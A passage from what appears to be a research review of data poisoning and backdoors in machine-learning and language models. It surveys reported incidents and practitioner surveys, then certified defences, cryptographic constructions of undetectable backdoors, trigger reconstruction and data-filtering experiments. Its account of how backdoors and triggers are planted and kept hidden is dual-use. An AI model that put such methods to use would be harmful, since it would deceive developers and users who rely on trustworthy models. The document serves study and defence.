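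Lists of real poisoning cases often include research. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, presents four prominent real-world examples. One is Carlini and colleagues' work on Wikipedia and LAION, in which the researchers poisoned no public data. Another is a 2018 study on the blood thinner warfarin. The other two are Microsoft's chatbot Tay and a network of Russian propaganda sites.

### Poisoned training data

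Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post offensive messages. These posts alone do not show that the attackers changed the model, because Tay would repeat a user's words on request, which requires no learning.

Nisos, a security company, also counts attacks on Gmail's spam filter as real-world poisoning. Spammers have an obvious motive to poison a filter, and they can try to do so if it learns from incoming mail. But spam can also get through because of its wording, without changing what the filter has learned. To show that poisoning worked, investigators would have to compare the filter's decisions with and without the attackers' messages in its training data, as Graham-Cumming did in his test.

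In a survey reported in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an anonymous respondent wrote that a partner company's employees, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, were stalling or sabotaging the work and harming the models. These employees were insiders, and the respondent did not say how many labels they changed.

Another respondent described a malware detector that performed worse than its predecessor because one family of malware was over-represented in the training data. A badly configured filter had caused the imbalance, which looked like poisoning.

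*AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes a covert Chinese industry that puts false data and backdoors into large AI models. The entry's AI-generated summary names no affected model, so readers cannot check whether the false data changed a model's training or only the web pages that chatbots look up.

Some artists and activists poison data openly. An August 2026 TechRadar feature, *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, describes a growing movement that aims to make future models less useful by feeding them bad data. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, a Polish review of these methods, notes that some writers compare them to civil disobedience, but doubts that they are effective resistance.

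Besides Nightshade, artists can use Glaze, which comes from the same university and is meant to stop image generators from copying their style. Wilkowski cites a study that found such protections fairly easy to get around, for example by resizing the image. Someone who wants to copy a style can try several ways around the one protection the artist has committed to. The study's results on style copying do not settle whether Nightshade would affect a large training run.

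It would be hard to show that these campaigns had worked, because models also learn from ordinary errors on the web. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced text from the activist service Poison Fountain into Common Crawl, but did not test its effect on a model.

### Planted web pages

The largest reported case of planted web pages is the Pravda network, which has about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It adds that the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, had already warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers.

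NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, the chatbots repeated the claims 33.55% of the time and gave no answer 18.22% of the time. Meduza (2025) reported the findings under a headline about flooded training data, but the NewsGuard passage it quoted was about data that chatbots retrieve.

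*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, disputes both the scale of the problem and its cause. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each one four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the site to support the claim.

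Almost all the citations came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream media had not covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reputable sources are scarce, rather than successful manipulation. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable because only five of the researchers' 13 prompts came from NewsGuard.

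An attacker would also benefit from finding or creating a data void, because a planted page has little competition there.

Neither result shows that the network changed a model's parameters. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same questions with web search turned off and compare models trained before and after the false claims appeared.

In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed that a single page can be enough to mislead a search tool. He published an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship that does not exist. Germain reported in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that both tools then repeated the claim. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that the experiment began with a tip about manipulating such tools.

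The security expert Bruce Schneier covered the hoax in a post called *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Despite the title, the hoax's speed suggests that chatbots retrieved the hoax article rather than learning it in training. A reader's comment quoted an answer from the chatbot Grok that put the delay at about 24 hours, which is far too short for several companies to train and release new models. Grok's answer also described the hoax article as a deliberate fake, so the correction had reached at least one chatbot by late February.

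Wilkowski gives a similar example from the same month, when Google's AI Overviews described an invented cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese.

### Malicious files on sharing sites

Some reports of backdoored models describe ordinary malware. Certain model file formats can contain code that runs when a user loads the file, so an attacker can take over the user's computer without training anything. The model may behave normally.

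*Data poisoning*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, claims that the threat is no longer theoretical and cites a case from May 2026 as evidence. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found malware in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face. The case shows that attackers use model-sharing sites, but it is not an example of poisoned training data.

Earlier reports describe the same kind of attack. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites a news story about 100 models on Hugging Face that could execute malicious code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites a story about models that targeted data scientists with a "silent backdoor". This kind of backdoor gives an attacker access to a computer and is unrelated to triggers in a model's input.

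Malicious files are easier to document than poisoned training because an investigator can open the file and find the code.

### What practitioners say they have seen

Surveys can uncover incidents that companies never made public, but many ask what practitioners worry about rather than what they have experienced. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them in security-sensitive fields. Poisoning received ten votes as the attack that would affect the organisation most, followed by model stealing with six. The researchers suggest that Tay's fame may explain the interest in poisoning. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools.

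In Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, 24 of 139 practitioners (17.3%) said they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. A follow-up question asking for a description considerably changed the interpretation of that figure.

| What the 24 respondents described | Number |
|---|---|
| Altered or unusual inputs that misled a finished model | 3 |
| Poisoned training data | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
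| Other security problems, such as hijacked computers | 4 |
| Too little to classify | 9 |

Two respondents (1.4% of the sample) described poisoning, and one of those replies was vague. Two of the three cases of misleading inputs involved self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to the training data, and only 6.6% said that the data were publicly accessible. By contrast, the attacks in 13 of the 16 poisoning papers used for comparison altered 10–30% of the training data, and those in the other three altered more. The researchers suggest that outsiders' limited access may help explain why so few incidents are known.

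That explanation is weaker for few-sample attacks, which do not need a large share of the data. Among the practitioners who kept their training data closed, about 17% still took more than half of it from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, so they could inherit a backdoor even if their own data were clean.

A 2025 survey reported far more victims. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that IO, which sells compliance software, commissioned a poll of 3,001 security managers in Britain and the United States. According to IO's press release, 26% of their organisations had suffered data poisoning in the past year, which it describes as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems. That would be about 780 organisations in the sample.

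The gap between 26% and 1.4% is too large to be due to chance. If Grosse and colleagues' respondents in 2022 had been a random sample, two cases out of 139 would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 0.2–5%. AI use spread between the two surveys, which may explain some of the difference, and security managers may hear of incidents that other staff do not.

The 26% figure is poor evidence of how often poisoning succeeds, because it may include faulty filters, manipulated search results and ordinary bad data as well as confirmed attacks. Most of the incidents in the 2022 survey turned out to be something else, or impossible to classify, once respondents described them. Some respondents were also highly concerned about an attack that the researchers had made up, although its average rating was lower than those of the real attacks.

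Survey results also differ on how prepared companies feel. In IO's poll, 86% of respondents felt prepared for data poisoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*. A year later, the consultancy PwC asked 3,934 business and technology leaders about cyber threats, and they felt least ready for attacks on AI systems (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*; Muncaster, 2026, *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*).

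Practitioners' stated concern about poisoning depends on the other options a survey offers. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey summarised in Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, 52% of respondents named data exposure as their top concern and 10% named data poisoning.

*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals about what they use to secure AI. They most often used general-purpose tools and processes they already had, and least often used products made specifically for AI security. Ordinary security tools may catch a malicious file, but they are not designed to find a behaviour hidden in a model's parameters.

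### Rare attacks or unseen ones

The small number of public cases could mean that attacks are rare or that victims do not notice them. Silence from victims who do notice would also keep the number down:

public cases = successful attacks × share noticed × share of those published

For example, four successful attacks would lead to two public cases if victims noticed all of them and disclosed half. A thousand would also lead to two if victims noticed 1% and disclosed a fifth of those.

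The main argument that these attacks are rare is that attackers have easier options. One security analyst told Kumar and colleagues, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box". The 2024 collection of incidents supports this argument, since many of the 32 resulted from failures to follow standard security and privacy practices. Poisoning pretraining data also takes longer to produce a result than some other attacks. A malicious model file can give an attacker control of a computer as soon as someone loads it, and the hot-dog hoax took 20 minutes of work, according to Germain's headline.

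Practitioners who dismissed poisoning in the 2022 survey most often said that outsiders could not reach the data, a reason that came up 14 times. Eight replies doubted that anyone would be motivated enough. These reasons apply more to criminals who want quick money than to a state agency or a disgruntled employee.

Attacks may go unnoticed because backdoored models can pass ordinary tests. Victims may also have no way to investigate a model that misbehaves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists attacks on a model's integrity among the incidents that lack clear means of detection, attribution or repair. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of a 100-point scale, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use.

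Some attacks cannot stay hidden. Damage to a model's overall performance shows up in ordinary tests, and propaganda works only if it appears in the model's answers. A backdoor is of little use to the attacker until someone activates it, and each activation gives the victim a chance to notice. A subtle payload could still go unnoticed, because one insecure line of code or one misclassified email looks like an ordinary mistake.

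Reports of attacks by ordinary criminals are probably scarce because such attacks are rare, since these criminals have quicker ways to make money. The public record is almost no evidence of how many dormant backdoors exist, because it would look much the same whether there were none or hundreds.

Better reporting would only partly help. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act already requires incident reports, but no standard exists for reporting security incidents involving AI agents. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found a similar lack of practical standards for AI security incidents in general. A reporting duty can increase the share of noticed attacks that become public, but it cannot reveal attacks that nobody noticed. The AI Incident Database has the same limit because journalists, users and researchers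 submit its entries (*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 2025).

An audit of randomly chosen models could separate the two explanations if its organisers also measured how much the auditors miss. They could secretly add models with known backdoors to the sample. If the auditors catch a share s of those and find no real backdoors in n other models, the 95% upper limit on the share of backdoored models is roughly

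3 ÷ (n × s)

With 1,000 models and a detection rate of 80%, the limit is about 0.4%, which would be good evidence that backdoors are rare. If the detection rate were only 5%, the same clean result would put the limit at 6%. The calculation assumes that real backdoors are no harder to find than the planted ones, which may be too optimistic.

Future surveys could ask respondents what happened and how they knew it was an attack, as Grosse and colleagues partly did in 2022. Researchers can also look for unpublished cases in discussions where developers ask each other for help. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) uses such discussions from community platforms to study security problems.

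Evidence from attackers would be even more useful, because it does not depend on victims noticing an attack. For example, invoices from the Chinese industry described in the OECD's entry could show whether its customers pay for poisoned training data or only for planted web pages.

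## Proofs about what a defence can and cannot guarantee

A dormant backdoor may leave no trace in the incident record, so a defender may want protection that doesn't depend on noticing an attack. A certified defence is a training method with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned samples cannot change a given prediction. The proof covers every sample an attacker could write, so it also holds against adaptive attacks, those designed with knowledge of the defence.

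### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, presented what they believed was the first such defence against an attacker who can insert or delete any training samples. It splits the data into k parts, trains a separate model on each part and has the models vote on every input. A hash function, a fixed rule for turning a sample into a number, assigns each sample to a part. The number depends only on the sample, so inserting one sample can't move any others to a different part. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each part and fix the random seed.

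One inserted sample therefore affects one part and at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by two. Inserting m samples can cut the lead by at most 2m, so the prediction is safe if

lead > 2m

Suppose that 100 models classify a picture, and 70 vote for "dog", 20 for "cat" and 10 for other labels. If an attacker inserts 24 samples, "dog" still wins by at least 46 votes to 44. With 25, the vote could be tied at 45. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part of the training data.

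The defender doesn't need clean data to use this guarantee. If the models trained on possibly poisoned data give "dog" a lead of 50, and the attacker made at most 24 changes, then models trained on the clean data would also have chosen "dog". The same reasoning works for an input that contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data, which a sticker covering the whole object might do.

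The defence can withstand far more insertions on some tasks than on others. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi certified the prediction against more than 500 insertions on handwritten digits, 20 on German road signs and nine on CIFAR-10. Handwritten digits are easy to learn from a small part of the data, so the defender can split the data into many parts. A variant of the method protects against attackers who can only change labels. Each of its models learns from all the images but only from the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10, this variant certified at least half of the test images against more than 300 changed labels. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample in several models in a structured way.

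### What splitting the data costs

Wang and Feizi measured this drawback on ImageNet with the pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They also planted a simple backdoor by adding a black square to 32 of the 1.28 million training images and changing their labels. The second column of the table gives the largest number of insertions the vote could withstand if all the models agreed.

| Number of parts | Insertions withstood, at most | Accuracy on clean images | Seconds to classify 50,000 images | Backdoor success rate |
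|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 0 | 52.5% | 15 | 70.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 35.9% | 29 | 54.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 26.0% | 47 | 47.4% |
| 16 | 7 | 18.3% | 119 | 22.5% |

Splitting the data into three parts lowered accuracy by almost 17 percentage points and protected against a single inserted image. Computing time was less of a problem, because a model that learns from less data can be smaller. Training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one. Accuracy fell less on an easier task, in which a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the top 100 guesses. It went from 97.0% with one model to 83.2% with 16.

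The last column shows that voting can help even when the attacker exceeds the certified number of poisoned images. Sixteen models can't guarantee anything against 32 poisoned images, but each model's part of the training data contained only about two of them, which was often too few to backdoor the model. Wang and Feizi found that their attacks weakened when the dataset shrank and the poisoning rate stayed the same, which is further evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters. The protection weakens as the attacker adds images. With 128 poisoned images, the backdoor succeeded 83.5% of the time against 16 models and 95.0% against one.

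The certified version looks impractical for pretraining a language model. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, which could corrupt up to 250 parts. The clean parts must outnumber those, so the defender needs at least 501 parts, even if all the clean models agree. Dividing the 260 billion tokens of the largest experiment by 501 leaves about 0.5 billion for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion, and a vote among hundreds of such models would not restore abilities that none of them has.

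However, the certificate assumes that a single document can take over a model, whereas Souly and colleagues' attack failed even with 100. If the training data were split into three parts, each would contain about 83 of the attack's 250 documents, and the attacker would have to backdoor two of the three models to win the vote. This might stop the original attack, provided that the attacker can't steer documents into chosen parts. But an attacker could respond by planting about three times as many documents, so a small number of parts would make an attack harder without ruling it out. This estimate comes from combining separate experiments, not from testing the defence.

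Splitting only the fine-tuning data is more practical, since every model can start from the same pretrained one. Text is still harder to certify than labels, because changing one word affects all the words after it and many changes are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore calculate both how many training samples an attacker must change to alter the text at all and how many they must change to produce a particular harmful output.

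They tested the second kind of guarantee on an agent that calls software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid call. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning, although a single model trained on all 50,000 examples would be a better comparison. Running the 500 models one after another on a single processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove most of the delay but require far more hardware.

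This guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so a backdoor in the shared pretrained model would affect all 500 voters. Ghitu and Wicker also describe triggered backdoors as an open problem. Each certificate applies to one prompt, so certificates for ordinary test prompts do not cover prompts that contain a trigger.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A cleverer method might withstand more poison without losing so much accuracy. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on how much any method can achieve. Suppose that the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to predict the right answer for a given input. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N samples, no defence can tolerate more than about

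N ÷ n

poisoned samples, where "about" leaves out a constant factor. The attacker in the conjecture knows what clean data look like and can remove samples as well as insert them.

If learning takes n samples and one in every n is poisoned, a random selection of that size will contain one poisoned sample on average, and is likely to contain at least one.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple problems. In one, the inputs are unrelated, so the learner can only memorise each input's label. If a million training samples (N) are spread evenly over 1,000 inputs, the dataset contains about 1,000 copies of each input. A learner needs roughly 1,000 random samples (n) to have a good chance of seeing one particular input, so N ÷ n is also about 1,000. An attacker who changes that many samples can alter every copy of one input, which removes all the evidence about its label. The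 other proofs cover matching known groups of inputs to their labels, and classes that form round clusters with a bell-curve distribution.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves a related and more general result for problems with two labels. The attacker knows which input the model will face and can replace a share η of the training data. If some classifier of the chosen type fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is proportional to d × η, where d is the VC dimension. A learner can therefore guarantee an error below ε only if at most about εN ÷ d samples are poisoned. Learning to the same accuracy from clean data takes n ≈ d ÷ ε samples, so this limit is again about N ÷ n. The limit describes the worst case, and a particular task may be easier to defend.

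Real data rarely allow a perfect fit. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that when no perfect fit exists, the extra error from poisoning is proportional to √(d × η), even for the best randomized learner. If d × η is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, so the same amount of poison can do much more damage than it would if a perfect fit existed.

If the conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A defender can split the N training samples into N ÷ n parts, each just large enough to learn from, and a clear majority will hold even if a fixed share of the parts is corrupted. Further progress would then have to come from models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by using stronger data augmentation to make their models more data-efficient. The vote could then withstand twice as many poisoned samples on CIFAR-10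 and three times as many on road signs, with similar accuracy.

The conjecture is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of documents their attack needed did not grow with the dataset. N ÷ n does grow with the dataset, but the conjecture limits what the best defence can tolerate, and ordinary training includes no defence. If the dataset grows twentyfold and the task stays the same, a defender who uses voting can have 20 times as many parts of the same size and withstand about 20 times as much poison. A developer who trains one model on all the data gets no such benefit.

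The value of n also depends on the input, and clean data contain little information about inputs with a trigger. Suppose a learner can find out how to treat the trigger only from clean samples that contain it, and these make up a share q of the data. The learner needs about 1 ÷ q samples to see one, so N ÷ n is about N × q, the number of clean samples that contain the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, this number is zero however large the dataset is. A learner that ignores unfamiliar strings by default doesn't need such samples. Voting relies on this default, because the models trained on clean parts of the data have to outvote the others on an input unlike any they have seen.

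### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A developer who can't use a certified defence can't always rely on testing the finished model for backdoors instead. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a model can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

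Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The attacker builds this check into the model, which changes its answer if the least significant digits of an input contain a valid signature for the rest of it. A tester who only sends inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Even someone who has seen triggered inputs can't make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, but it isn't guaranteed to stay hidden from a tester who can inspect the model's parameters.

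The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws one layer of weights at random and trains only what comes after it. The attacker follows the method but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling these weights from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

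This second result is far from covering modern language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which is not true of a pretrained model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version, but that version lacks the link to the hard problem that the proof of undetectability depends on.

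Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also criticise the strength of the random-features backdoor, reporting that someone without the secret can efficiently find changes to an input that fool the model better than those made with it. Their own construction covers networks with many layers, and even a tester with unlimited computing power would have little chance of detecting it. But the first layer must consist of random weights that training never changes, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences between inputs too much. It is also a different kind of backdoor, which lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, but not choose that output.

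In all these proofs the attacker controls the training, unlike an outsider who can only add a few poisoned samples. The 2022 paper notes that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably not meet its definition of undetectable, because existing statistical tests can pick up traces of them. A customer who pays someone else to train a model could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the provider followed the agreed procedure. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the proof helps only when the provider supplies computing power and the customer already knows how the model should be trained.

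A defender can also check each input as it arrives, which sometimes works even when no test of the model alone would. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who may alter the model freely but whose method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender collects the model's answers to other random inputs, uses them to learn how to predict the answer to the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the model's actual answer. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a vote makes the check more reliable. The check is efficient for any type of model that can be learned efficiently from examples. However, Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient check exists for general computer programs of moderate size, because the attacker can scramble the program so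 that nobody can work out what it does.

### Reconstructing a backdoor from trigger examples

Outsiders who can only poison data are in a weaker position. Their triggers can still be more complex than a fixed string, such as a writing style or a combination of several words. Blocking one triggered input would not stop the next, so the defender needs the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is as hard to recover as a secret key if the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned data.

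The proof treats installing a backdoor as a form of learning:

1. The attacker takes m inputs and labels each according to the rule, pairing triggers with the payload and other inputs with normal answers.
2. Training on these examples produces a model that applies the rule correctly to most new inputs. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from m labelled examples.
3. A defender who has m such examples can run the same procedure and obtain a model that recognises triggers just as accurately.

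An attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can influence the model only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions were 85–93% accurate. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for both attackers and defenders, no better than guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

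The match also held for three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the trigger.

| Kind of trigger | Accuracy of the attacker's model | Accuracy of the defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

The theorem does not contradict the proofs of undetectable backdoors, because the attackers in those proofs tamper with the model's random numbers or parameters. It also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised to carry hidden information, so it would not cover the text that Bouaziz and colleagues crafted with gradients in *Winter Soldier*. Running "the same procedure" for a backdoor planted in pretraining could be very expensive, because it would mean another pretraining run. A defender could try fine-tuning an existing model instead, as Kaneko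 did.

The theorem's most important limit is that it assumes the defender already has correctly labelled examples of the trigger. If an attack needed only 250 poisoned samples, the defender would not need many examples either, but they could be very hard to find. If one ordinary input in ten million contained the trigger, the defender would have to search about 2.5 billion random inputs to collect 250 examples. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident.

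One of Kaneko's experiments measured how many examples a defender needs when starting with none. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear together. A tool called Piccolo searched the backdoored model for likely triggers, and the model's responses supplied the labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the payload, a fixed sentence, so a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have a harder task.

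### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without any examples of its trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand-washing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The paper's method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty computer programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around after a fixed maximum, as on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so a user who repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result will get the right sum almost every time, without needing to know which inputs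 cause errors.

The same idea can protect a model that predicts a number, if the true answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with the input of interest, gets the model's predictions at both, and extends the line through those predictions to estimate the answer. The defender repeats this and takes the median estimate. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so the attacker can't corrupt many of these predictions without lowering the model's overall accuracy.

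This differs from randomised smoothing, a common defence that adds noise to an input and combines the model's answers to the noisy copies. Those copies all lie near the original input, and an attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout that region with little effect on its average accuracy.

In the linear case, the method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of features. But it magnifies errors, so in the basic version the model's error on most inputs must be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the answer, where n is the number of features. With 100 features and an acceptable error of 1, the model's predictions on most inputs must be accurate to within 0.0005.

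Goldwasser and colleagues also prove results for polynomial functions and for a class that includes small decision trees. In some of these cases, the defender can produce a complete clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. Every version requires the true answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern and the defender to know how ordinary inputs are distributed. The attacker can corrupt the model in any way, provided that it passes an ordinary accuracy test. The right answers to open-ended questions are unlikely to follow a linear rule or a simple polynomial, so these proofs do not yet provide a way to clean a language model.

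## Experiments on filtering, detecting, removing and containing backdoors

Certified defences reduce accuracy too much or require too much computation for pretraining a large language model, so developers rely on methods supported by experiments rather than proofs. They can filter poisoned samples out of the training data, inspect the finished model for backdoors, try to remove them, or limit the harm that a backdoored model can do.

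### Filtering the training data

A filter can miss many poisoned samples and still stop an attack. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. Cutting the number from 250 to 100 would therefore have been enough, which requires a recall (the share of poisoned samples that the filter finds) of

1 − 100 ÷ 250 = 60%

If the attacker plants 2,500 documents instead, the filter has to find 2,400 of them, a recall of 96%. The threshold of 100 comes from one payload, and other attacks will have different thresholds.

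Filters also discard clean documents by mistake. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of a billion clean documents throws away ten million. A developer may accept that loss, since ordinary quality filters already discard most web text. But nobody can check ten million documents by hand. If the filter also catches 150 poisoned documents, they make up only about one in 67,000 of those discarded, so the developer could stop an attack without learning that it had happened.

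Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed an early filter for image classifiers. It uses the poisoned network itself to find the poisoned images:

1. Train a network on the possibly poisoned data.
2. For each label, collect the features that the network computes for the images with that label, and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
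4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and remove the images with the highest scores.
5. Train a new network on the remaining images.

A network that has learned a backdoor relies heavily on the trigger, so its features for poisoned images are far from its features for clean images with the same label. The raw pixels do not show this separation, and the filter failed when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the pixels.

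The filter was tested on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger. In most cases, it removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the filter removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, it removes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

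The theory behind the filter also suggests that it suits large attacks better than small ones. Tran and colleagues prove that it separates the two groups if

(distance between the groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. If a tenth of the class is poisoned, the averages must be about 8σ apart. If the share is 0.01%, they must be about 245σ apart, because so few samples hardly affect the direction in which the features vary most. The filter may work when this condition fails, but the proof no longer covers it. A pretraining collection also has no labels to divide the documents into classes.

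Clean-label attacks are harder to filter out. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on poisoned images that carry correct labels and no visible trigger. Each test had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the filter flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

### Filtering with a few confirmed examples

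A defender who has already found some poisoned samples can look for others like them. The method in *SAGE* needs 22 verified images on CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate dataset turns every image into a list of features. The method then estimates the probability that image i is poisoned as

[sum over verified images j of g(j) × e^(τ × s(i, j))] ÷ [sum over verified images j of e^(τ × s(i, j))]

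Here g(j) is 1 for a confirmed poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, s(i, j) is the similarity between the features of images i and j, and τ sets how much weight the closest matches get. If an image is equally similar to all 22, the estimate is 2 ÷ 22, or 9%. If τ is 10 and the image has a similarity of 0.9 to the two poisoned images and 0.3 to the clean ones, the estimate is about 98%. The method removes every image with an estimate of at least 50%.

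Against three clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and cut the attacks' success rates to between 0% and 5%. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, or roughly 0.5–1% of all the clean images. Its recall of at least 96% would be enough for the 2,500-document example, but on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, recall fell to about 50%, which would be too low even for 250 documents. The success rate of the attack on Tiny ImageNet still fell from 30% to 10%.

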